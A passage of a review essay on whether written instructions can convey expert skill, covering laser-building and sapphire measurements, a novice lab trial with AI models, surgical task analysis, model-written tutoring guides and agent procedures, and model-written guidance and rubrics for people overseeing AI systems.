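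In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what someone could learn from a visit. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

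Builders could also learn from contact with other teams which instructions to ignore. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. A British team found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British team had filed theirs roughly to shape, an American team had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks the teams could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

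Even a visit was often not enough, because the people who had built a working laser did not fully understand it. One of them had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced design worked. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

### Measuring the quality of sapphire

A later case involved a measurement rather than a machine. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, meaning that it keeps vibrating for a long time once set in motion. A team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody in the West measured more than about 50 million. Most mistakes lower the measured Q because they let energy leak out through whatever is holding the crystal.

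*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a team in Glasgow finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't achieve a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow team spent three more weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left behind. He then checked his records and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

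The visits had taught the team to hang the crystal from a very short length of fine silk instead of a longer steel wire, and to do most test runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the preparation time of about two and a half hours. Above all, they learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a Q once several runs agreed, whereas the Russian would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

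A book by the Moscow team had already noted that a film of fat, such as pork fat, mattered where the thread touched the crystal. But the right amount is hard to describe. The thread may stick and slip if there is too little fat, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. The Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, which worked for only some of his Glasgow colleagues because others had drier skin.

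Most of the lessons from the visits would fit into a few sentences of better instructions. Collins suggests that scientists also report how many months and attempts a result took them, and how many attempts it still takes. With that information, the Glasgow team would have known not to give up too soon.

### Were the papers just badly written?

These cases show that some highly trained people needed more than published accounts, and they show in detail what was missing. They don't show how often written instructions fail. Collins doesn't say how many laboratories tried to build the laser from papers alone. If five tried and each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in 20. Contact may not have been essential for the sapphire measurement, since an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian result independently in 1999.

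Poor writing could plausibly explain much of the trouble with the laser. Collins says the early papers were meant to establish who had built it first and did little else. Some scientists also admitted that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything useful, because the visitors were competitors. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When Collins was writing, an American laboratory had started to build a laser from this article, but he didn't yet know whether the laser would work. The laboratory's staff had already phoned the people who wrote the article to check the measurements.

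The builders could not have included details they hadn't noticed, however well they wrote. But once someone realises that a lead must be short, anyone can write that down. The laser study is therefore good evidence that experts leave out important information, but weak evidence that the information can't be put into words.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI models could help people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour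 lesson on using AI, but no task instructions and no help from staff.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, one of which was growing cells. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
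| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times that of the group without AI, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had assumed completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

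The trial did show signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. It also had a higher success rate on that task, but the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. Regular attenders in the two groups may differ in ways that random assignment no longer balances. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers later added an analysis of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

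No experts took part, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between novices and experts AI closed. The comparison group could use textbooks, published methods and videos, so the trial shows what AI advice added to these, not how novices do without instructions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

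Over half of the novices in the internet-only group grew cells successfully without AI. Polanyi would presumably have expected them to need a teacher, and the researchers had expected few to succeed, because scientists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and judge their health.

### Whether the advice or the hands failed

The low completion rate could reflect bad advice, poor use of good advice or a lack of manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find the cause. They focused on a core task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer.

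In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group counted as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan on their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Another 31 had a plan that would have failed regardless of their hands-on skill. The remaining 17 never requested any materials.

The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%. People with unworkable plans might not have done as well even with better advice, because those who choose a workable plan may also be more careful at the bench. Still, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed had an unworkable plan, which is strong evidence that manual skill was not the only obstacle.

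Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice and answered badly written questions poorly. Novices may also have been unable to spot a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so asking more questions doesn't seem to have helped. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose staff helped run the trial, points out that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together.

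Novices using AI do much better when the task is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so people can fail to make full use of a model even when the task needs no manual skill.

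The models in the laboratory trial are now out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A trial with current models could therefore show a larger benefit.

Some other results are more favourable. Internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. However, measuring how much the model contributed requires a comparison group, because many novices in the 2025 trial grew cells without AI.

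### What practice adds to good instructions

The Zambian malaria study tests explicit teaching better, because some volunteers had only the clear instructions and others also had training. Training accounted for about a third of the total gain. It combined a demonstration, practice and coaching, so practice with feedback may account for less than a third.

The relative benefits of instructions and training varied greatly between steps. Better instructions produced almost all the improvement in writing the patient's name on the test, whereas training did more than the instructions to improve finger preparation and prompt disposal of the used lancet. Throwing away a lancet takes little dexterity, so practice may have helped people remember a step in the middle of a procedure, as well as perform it skilfully.

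Manual skill may take less time to learn than expert judgment. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish muscle memory from expert judgment that could be put into words but usually hasn't been. They estimate from their own laboratory experience that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose faults that no manual covers takes years. Although informal, these estimates suggest that a novice who has mastered the movements may still be stuck when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason.

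One way to tell skill that just hasn't been written down from skill that needs practice is to add the missing instruction and see whether beginners improve at once. The instruction "Keep the capacitor close to the electrode" would probably help a laser builder immediately. "Leave a thin film of grease" would help less, because a beginner has to hang and measure several crystals to learn how thin the film should be.

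## Studies of who writes the better instructions: experts or models

Experts who write instructions often leave out steps they no longer notice themselves doing. Researchers have counted these omissions in surgery and developed interviews to recover the missing steps. Other researchers instead have a computer work out the instructions, either from the problem itself or from records of what experts did.

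### What surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts into the airway through the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching it and compared what they taught with a list of 46 steps:

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted |
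|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons described how to carry out only 13% of the actions. The usual explanation is that years of practice make a skill automatic, so experts are no longer conscious of parts of it.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering those parts. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) used it for the same operation in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately and asked each about the equipment, when and when not to operate, every action, and every decision, including what would make them choose one option over another. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of the interview. The researchers then merged the six accounts, asked the surgeons to review the result,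 and turned it into a checklist. The chick-sexing sheet also came from outsiders who questioned an expert.

Merging several accounts is important because even a good interview with one expert misses steps. In the 2014 study, surgeons described 44% of the steps from memory and 66% when the interviewer prompted them, so each still missed about a third.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar pattern among trauma surgeons. Those who described from memory how to insert a shunt into the main artery of the thigh omitted nearly 70% of the decisions. A cognitive task analysis interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way and may simply have been good at explaining.

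The omission figures also depend on which steps are on the list. The 2014 list came from cognitive task analysis with other surgeons, so the study shows that surgeons leave out steps their colleagues mention, but not that a learner would go wrong without each of those steps.

Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to the usual lesson or to one based on the interviews. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice, then operated on a physical model while surgeons who didn't know which lesson they had received scored them. The interview group averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the other group 15.14. However, the researchers seem to have made the interview group's practice aid from the scoring checklist, so that group had in effect rehearsed the test. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

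Other results favour the method. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* reviews six randomised trials with 213 participants. In one, 100 medical students learned a wrist operation from either a video lecture or an app based on cognitive task analysis. The app users scored 89.3% on multiple-choice questions and the lecture group 75.6%, though the app's interactivity may have helped. In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark puts the average gain in learning at 45%, but Clark helped develop these methods. None of these results shows how close learners came to an expert's score.

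### Instructions computed from the problem

For some problems, a computer can find a good strategy without consulting an expert. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, did this for two tasks. In one, people had to choose the cheapest of three mortgages. Each had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five and a third for the following 25. All nine rates were hidden, and people could reveal up to three. In the other task, people planned a cheap road trip to a city with an airport and paid $10 each time they looked up a hotel price.

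The method has five steps:

1. The researchers describe the problem mathematically, including what each piece of information costs and how much it could matter.
2. An algorithm finds a near-optimal strategy for gathering information.
3. A second algorithm studies examples of that strategy in use and sums them up as a logical formula.
4. A third turns the formula into ordered steps.
5. A dictionary that the researchers wrote for each task translates the steps into English.

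For mortgages, the result was two sentences telling people to reveal the longest-term rates first and stop once they had seen them all or found the lowest possible rate. The fourth step matters because people find ordered steps easier to follow. In an earlier experiment with 42 people, 85% of choices matched the strategy with steps written by hand, compared with 69% with a flowchart.

The main experiment randomly assigned 55 people to work with advice and 54 without it. Those with advice chose the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those without. No experts took part, but if we assume they would have scored perfectly, the advice closed 64% of the gap between non-experts and experts. On the road trip task, the group with advice averaged 276 points, compared with 237 for the group without, even though only half of the advised group's choices matched the recommended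 strategy.

This shows that people can use instructions that came from an algorithm, but not that the algorithm writes better ones than a person would, because nobody tested advice written by an expert. The researchers also designed both tasks so that the long-term figures mattered most, and anyone who knew this could have written "check the long-term rates first".

### Working out a guide from what experts did

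Few problems are simple enough to solve this way, but many organisations keep records of their experts at work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could turn such records into a guide for novices. The records came from real online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each contained the last few messages before a pupil's mistake, the reply a novice tutor sent, and the reply an expert would have given instead.

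The researchers gave 320 of these exchanges to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process, which it wrote up as an eight-step guide. They also had it write one guide without seeing any exchanges and another from the exchanges but limited to three steps. The comparison guide came from an earlier team, which had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and summarised their reasoning in three steps.

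People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then each replied to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for caring and for usefulness, meaning how well the reply led pupils to correct themselves. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's.

| Guide | Gap to experts | Plausible range (95%) | Share of the gap closed |
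|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 | – |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 | 49% |
| By GPT-4o, without the exchanges | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 | 43% |
| By GPT-4o, from the exchanges, three steps only | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 | 45% |
| By GPT-4o, from the exchanges, any format | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 | 110% |

The eight-step guide from the exchanges did significantly better than every other guide. GPT-4o's guide without the exchanges did no better than the experts' own. The exchanges therefore seem to have mattered, but they didn't help when GPT-4o had to keep its guide to three steps.

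The novices with the best guide may still have trailed the experts by as much as 0.61 points, most of the 0.84-point gap without a guide. Everyone, including the group without a guide, also saw three expert replies as examples, so the gap for people with no help at all may be larger than 0.84 points.

### What the tutoring guide taught

Most of the best guide's advantage over the experts' guide was in tone. Its users scored 0.82 points higher on caring but only about 0.2 points higher on usefulness, a difference that was not statistically significant. The usefulness figure is calculated from the overall difference of 0.52, since the overall score is the average of the two ratings.

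The wording of the guides may explain this result. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. About 60% of replies from this group opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide instructs the tutor to identify the type of error, choose a strategy from a list of about ten, and identify the intention behind it. Encouraging the pupil is one strategy on the list, and the guide doesn't explain when to choose it.

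The experts' guide is therefore more a scheme for classifying replies than a set of instructions for beginners. An expert writing a page for new tutors might well have put "praise the attempt first" at the top. Tutors can easily put this advice into words, although Cho and colleagues interpret their result as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. The missing knowledge was what Collins calls relational, meaning that experts could have stated it but didn't, so a better interview might have recovered it.

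A further test supports this reading. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from two college teaching websites led to about the same overall scores as the guide from the exchanges, and one set of tips led to higher scores for caring. But replies written with the guide scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. GPT-4o had apparently learned something specific about teaching mathematics from the experts, but the human novices did not clearly benefit from it.

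The scoring also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. The scores are ratings of quality, with no independently correct answer to check them against, and nobody measured whether pupils learned more. GPT-4o both wrote the guides and rated the replies, though another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated a sample of 40 replies. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning.

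The experts' replies were not a very demanding standard either. Without any guide, GPT-4o came within 0.05 points of the experts on a version of the score that also counted how human a reply sounded, although in one published example it simply gave the pupil the answer.

Finally, the human novices saw only one of the ten versions of each guide that GPT-4o had written. The versions differed slightly in wording and order, so some of the best guide's advantage may come from one well-placed sentence. Repeating the experiment with several versions of each guide would show how much.

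### Procedures that AI agents write for themselves

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also use written procedures, which developers call "skills". Each skill is a folder with a page or more of instructions, sometimes with example files or short programs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, such as identifying flood risks from river data or analysing a hedge fund's official filings, with 18 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Automatic tests decided whether each result was right.

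Procedures that people had selected and reviewed raised the agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. On the flood task, for example, agents without help tried improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. When given a procedure that named the standard method US government hydrologists use, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also had an agent write procedures before a fresh copy attempted the task with them:

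| | No procedure | Agent's own procedure | Selected procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with procedures they had written themselves than with none, but bad advice explains only part of this. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the procedure. With Claude Code, writing the procedure sometimes took effort away from the task.

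Some procedures also stated errors as fact. Following one of them, the agent treated measurements as millimetres and gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation too. In the clearest success, the agent could inspect the software under test while writing its procedure, and the result was close to an answer key.

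The loss was much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, success fell by an average of 1.3 points when agents used their own procedures on 86 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in one earlier 86-task set, and that some of those have changed. Neither version showed a benefit, but in the current one the agents had no records of expert work when they wrote their procedures and were told not to solve the task first. GPT-4o was in much the same position when it wrote a tutoring guide without the exchanges.

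Human experts may not have written all the selected procedures. Contributors had to write the task descriptions themselves, and the researchers screened those descriptions for AI-generated text, but they did not screen the procedures. SkillsBench therefore compares reviewed procedures with unreviewed ones at least as much as it compares people with models.

Short and medium-length procedures raised success by 19 to 22 points, while the longest raised it by less than one point, though only five tasks had procedures that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, even selected procedures reduced success, for example by steering agents away from a simpler method that worked. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which procedures to load and search for them in a collection of 34,000.

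### Advice on one patient at a time

A model can also comment on each case directly, without a guide. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has tried both approaches. It first built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff of national guidelines for common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), these greatly improved adherence to the guidelines they covered but couldn't handle the wide range of patients staff see each day.

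Penda then introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

A later randomised trial tested whether the tool helped patients. It assigned 52 clinical officers to use a newer version and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to ReachMD. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and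 improved the quality of decisions.

Better decisions may still have helped some patients while hardly changing the average. Treatment seldom failed in either group, so there was little room to improve, and epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. One clinician told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

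AI Consult gives new advice for each patient, so the Penda results don't show that a model can write a good reusable guide. AI Consult can respond to unusual cases that no chart covers, but nobody can check its advice before the clinician sees it, and the clinician may not be able to tell when it is wrong. A reusable guide covers fewer situations, but experts can correct it and researchers can test it on novices before anyone relies on it. It also works when the model is unavailable.

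### What a model needs to write a better guide

The tutoring experiment is the best evidence that a model can write a more helpful guide than experts have produced. GPT-4o had 320 examples, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. Comparing the two may have shown it what experts do differently, though nobody tested expert replies alone. It probably needed far fewer examples. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, guides based on one to three examples gave unreliable results, but quality levelled off well before all 320 were used. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the examples.

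The records must also include what the expert was responding to. A written lesson contains nearly everything the tutor saw, but a model would learn much less from a fingerprint examiner's written conclusions, because the skill lies in reading the print. The model would also need the images, and would then have to describe what it found in words that a novice could apply.

A model that learns only from what experts do will also copy their mistakes. To improve on the experts' judgment, it needs data on which answers were right, such as biopsy results, later test scores or, as with the short lesson on comparing faces, known identities.

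Without such data, a model can still write a reasonable first draft. GPT-4o wrote a guide from general knowledge in a single prompt, and it closed 43% of the tutoring gap, close to the 49% for the guide from expert interviews. But the SkillsBench results show that an untested procedure can also worsen its user's performance, so someone should try the draft on novices first.

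## Tests of model-written guidance for checking AI systems

An overseer has to judge whether a more capable AI system did a task correctly, often without being able to do it alone. Someone without legal training can't easily tell whether an AI's answer about contract law is right, and experts will face the same difficulty as AI systems take on harder work. One response is to have an AI model write guidance for the overseer.

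### Searching for the text that helps people most

Imitative generalisation is the oversight proposal that relies most directly on written aids. It came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, set out a simpler version in 2021. The proposal is for cases in which a model has learned from more data than a person could study. People can train such a model only on questions whose answers they can check, and it may generalise badly to other questions. An AI system would instead search for a text that captures what can be learned from the data, and people would use that text to answer new questions themselves.

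The best text, z, is the one that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

- P(z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data.
- x is a case, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The sum covers all the labelled cases.
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that people give to the correct label if they assume the text is true.

The first part penalises a text that leads people to right answers for a silly reason. The second part rewards a text for leading people to right answers, as in a test of a field guide on verified specimens. People couldn't rate millions of candidate texts, so models would learn to predict their ratings. People would then use the winning text to label a sample of new cases, and another model would learn from those labels to label the rest.

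In Barnes's example of identifying dog breeds, every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. Two texts fit the labelled photographs equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under the other, any dog is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white. A neural network may well learn the second rule and miss the huskies on grass. Even people who have never seen a husky find that rule absurd, so the first text gets the higher score.

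The sensible text can still lose if people find it hard to apply. In an invented version of the example, people think the wolf description has a one in 100 chance of being right, and the snow rule one in a million. They give the correct label a probability of 90% with the wolf description, because looking like a wolf is a matter of judgment, and 95% with the snow rule. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

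| Text | Plausibility alone | Total with 100 photographs | Total with 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −15.1 | −110.0 |
| White at the bottom | −13.8 | −18.9 | −65.1 |

The wolf description scores better than the snow rule with 100 photographs but worse with 1,000, because the snow rule's penalty for absurdity is fixed while its advantage in ease of use grows with each photograph.

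Barnes doubted that text could teach this kind of skill. Explaining in words how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than teaching with examples, and looking for named features may not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition. The fingerprint experiments support this doubt, although the chick-sexing sheet shows that a short text sometimes works well. Barnes suggested adding diagrams, or replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have labels such as "detects dog ears". But labels can mislead too, since a network whose snow detector is labelled "husky detector" fits the original photographs just as well.

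Barnes regarded imitative generalisation as a research proposal with serious open questions, and no published experiment appears to have carried out the whole search. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues covers one part of the proposal, since a model turned examples into a guide for people, but the researchers did not search for the version that helped people most. Other researchers have tested simpler kinds of model-written guidance on people checking a model's work.

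### Research questions from the model under test

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each check a model's answers to 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

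For each question, participants first gave their own estimate, then read the model's answer and reasoning. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. About half also received a list of research questions, typically six, that the same model had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the first suggestion was to look up the two verbs that differed between the options.

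| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting every answer from the model | 75% |
| Model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Model's answer, research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research alone (ten people) | 73% |

The difference between 73% and 74% was not statistically significant, but the study was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the true effect of the research questions was probably between a loss of about three percentage points and a gain of about one.

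Checking the model's answers also did no better than accepting them all. The model was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Participants scored 74%, so they must have rejected slightly more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer made people more confident in its conclusion.

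The research questions seem to have made people more doubtful of the model only when it was right. People with the questions moved towards its correct answers less than people without them did, but both groups moved towards its wrong answers by about the same amount.

### Why the questions did not help

Recchia and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which can be partly tested with their data. The first is that the list distracted people from their own thinking. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the list (72% against 74%), while the other 39 did about equally well with and without it (75% against 74%). The second group earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did. Perhaps the bonus made people follow the list less mechanically. But the second group was small, so chance could also explain the difference,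 and even those participants gained no clear benefit from the list.

Another explanation is that the questions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, and only half of those the model had marked as high priority. But for every wrong answer, the experts thought at least one question would probably lead towards the truth, and people with the list still did no better on those cases. The poor questions may have made the good ones harder to notice.

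The subjects may also have been too specialised for non-experts to research in the time allowed, although the ten people who worked without AI reached 73% through online research alone. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Another two scored only 50% and 58%, so only some non-experts could do the task.

The results from those ten people suggest another way to use non-experts. Suppose someone who is right 73% of the time researches each question before seeing the model's answer, and makes errors independently of the model. They would disagree with the model on about 18 of the 48 questions, including about nine of the model's 12 errors. If an expert then settled only those disagreements, overall accuracy would reach 93%. The real figure would be lower because some questions are hard for everyone, and ten people are too few to give a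 reliable average. Still, whether the person does the research before or after seeing the model's answer may matter more than the list of questions.

In another experiment in the same paper, 192 people questioned a weaker model about four problems each. Some first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. Reading these didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other participants when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that guidance should include the case against the model's answer, not just a list of points to look up.

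An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging, since people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered what they already knew and trusted the model on everything else. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question its overseer can.

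### Rubrics written by people and by models

Models now often grade other models' work with rubrics, and they usually write the rubrics themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests these rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. For each request, two annotators independently wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Most of the final rubrics had four to six items.

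Two human judges then compared the answers in 100 of the pairs. They picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would score 50%. No human judged the answers without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's rubrics helped or hurt. The judges were also supposed to follow their rubric, and someone free to overrule a bad one might do better.

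The researchers tested model judges without a rubric. The last column of this table uses a judge's accuracy with the human-written rubric as the expert score.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 10% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 6% |
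| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 9% |

Most of the models could apply good criteria but couldn't come up with them. One request was for a program to convert any database query from one language to another, which can't be done in every case. The human-written rubric required the answer to state this. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and was written as if a complete solution existed, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered only 26 to 54% of the human-written criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones.

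Model-written rubrics would do better in ordinary use than they did in this test. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted, and those on which model judges reasoned badly. That is why DeepSeek scored below chance without a rubric.

People wrote the human rubrics and also supplied the preferences that counted as correct, so some of the advantage of human-written rubrics may come from shared taste. In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 would be worth after 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric accepts a calculation that assumes 3%. Many people would prefer to be asked, but others might be happy with a clearly labelled estimate.

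### Learning the criteria from people's choices

In June 2026, researchers almost eliminated this gap with a different method. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models left to themselves describe a good answer in general terms, such as clear and complete, which hardly helps to separate two similar answers. Their method works in four steps:

1. A model looks at pairs of answers with known human preferences and suggests criteria that tell the better answer from the worse one.
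2. A program learns how much weight each criterion should have and which criteria suit which requests.
3. The model studies the pairs that the criteria still get wrong or barely get right, writes new answers that are almost good enough, and adds criteria that catch them.
4. The program removes criteria that are redundant or seldom useful.

For each new request, the program picks six criteria from this bank. As the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was 55.2% accurate on RubricBench without a rubric, 59.0% with its own rubric, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human-written rubrics. The learned criteria closed 99% of the gap between the judge's own rubric and the human-written ones. They also worked for four other judges without retraining.

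Accuracy fell sharply, to 64.3%, when the researchers gave the six chosen criteria equal weight. Equal weights had worked well in the studies Dawes described, possibly because experts had already selected a few good cues, whereas a program chose these six from about a thousand candidates.

The learned criteria and the human-written rubrics disagreed on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. The largest remaining gap was on safety, where accuracy was 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare but serious distinctions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

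The method shows that a model can extract good criteria from human judgments, but it needed 36,591 pairs that people had already judged, so it doesn't show that a model can work out the criteria alone. For work that people can't judge at all, there would be no such judgments to learn from. All of the pairs came from a collection that RubricBench also draws on. The researchers removed pairs with overlapping text, but the training pairs and the benchmark could still reflect the same annotators' tastes. No people used the learned criteria.

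### What expert guidance adds and what it misses

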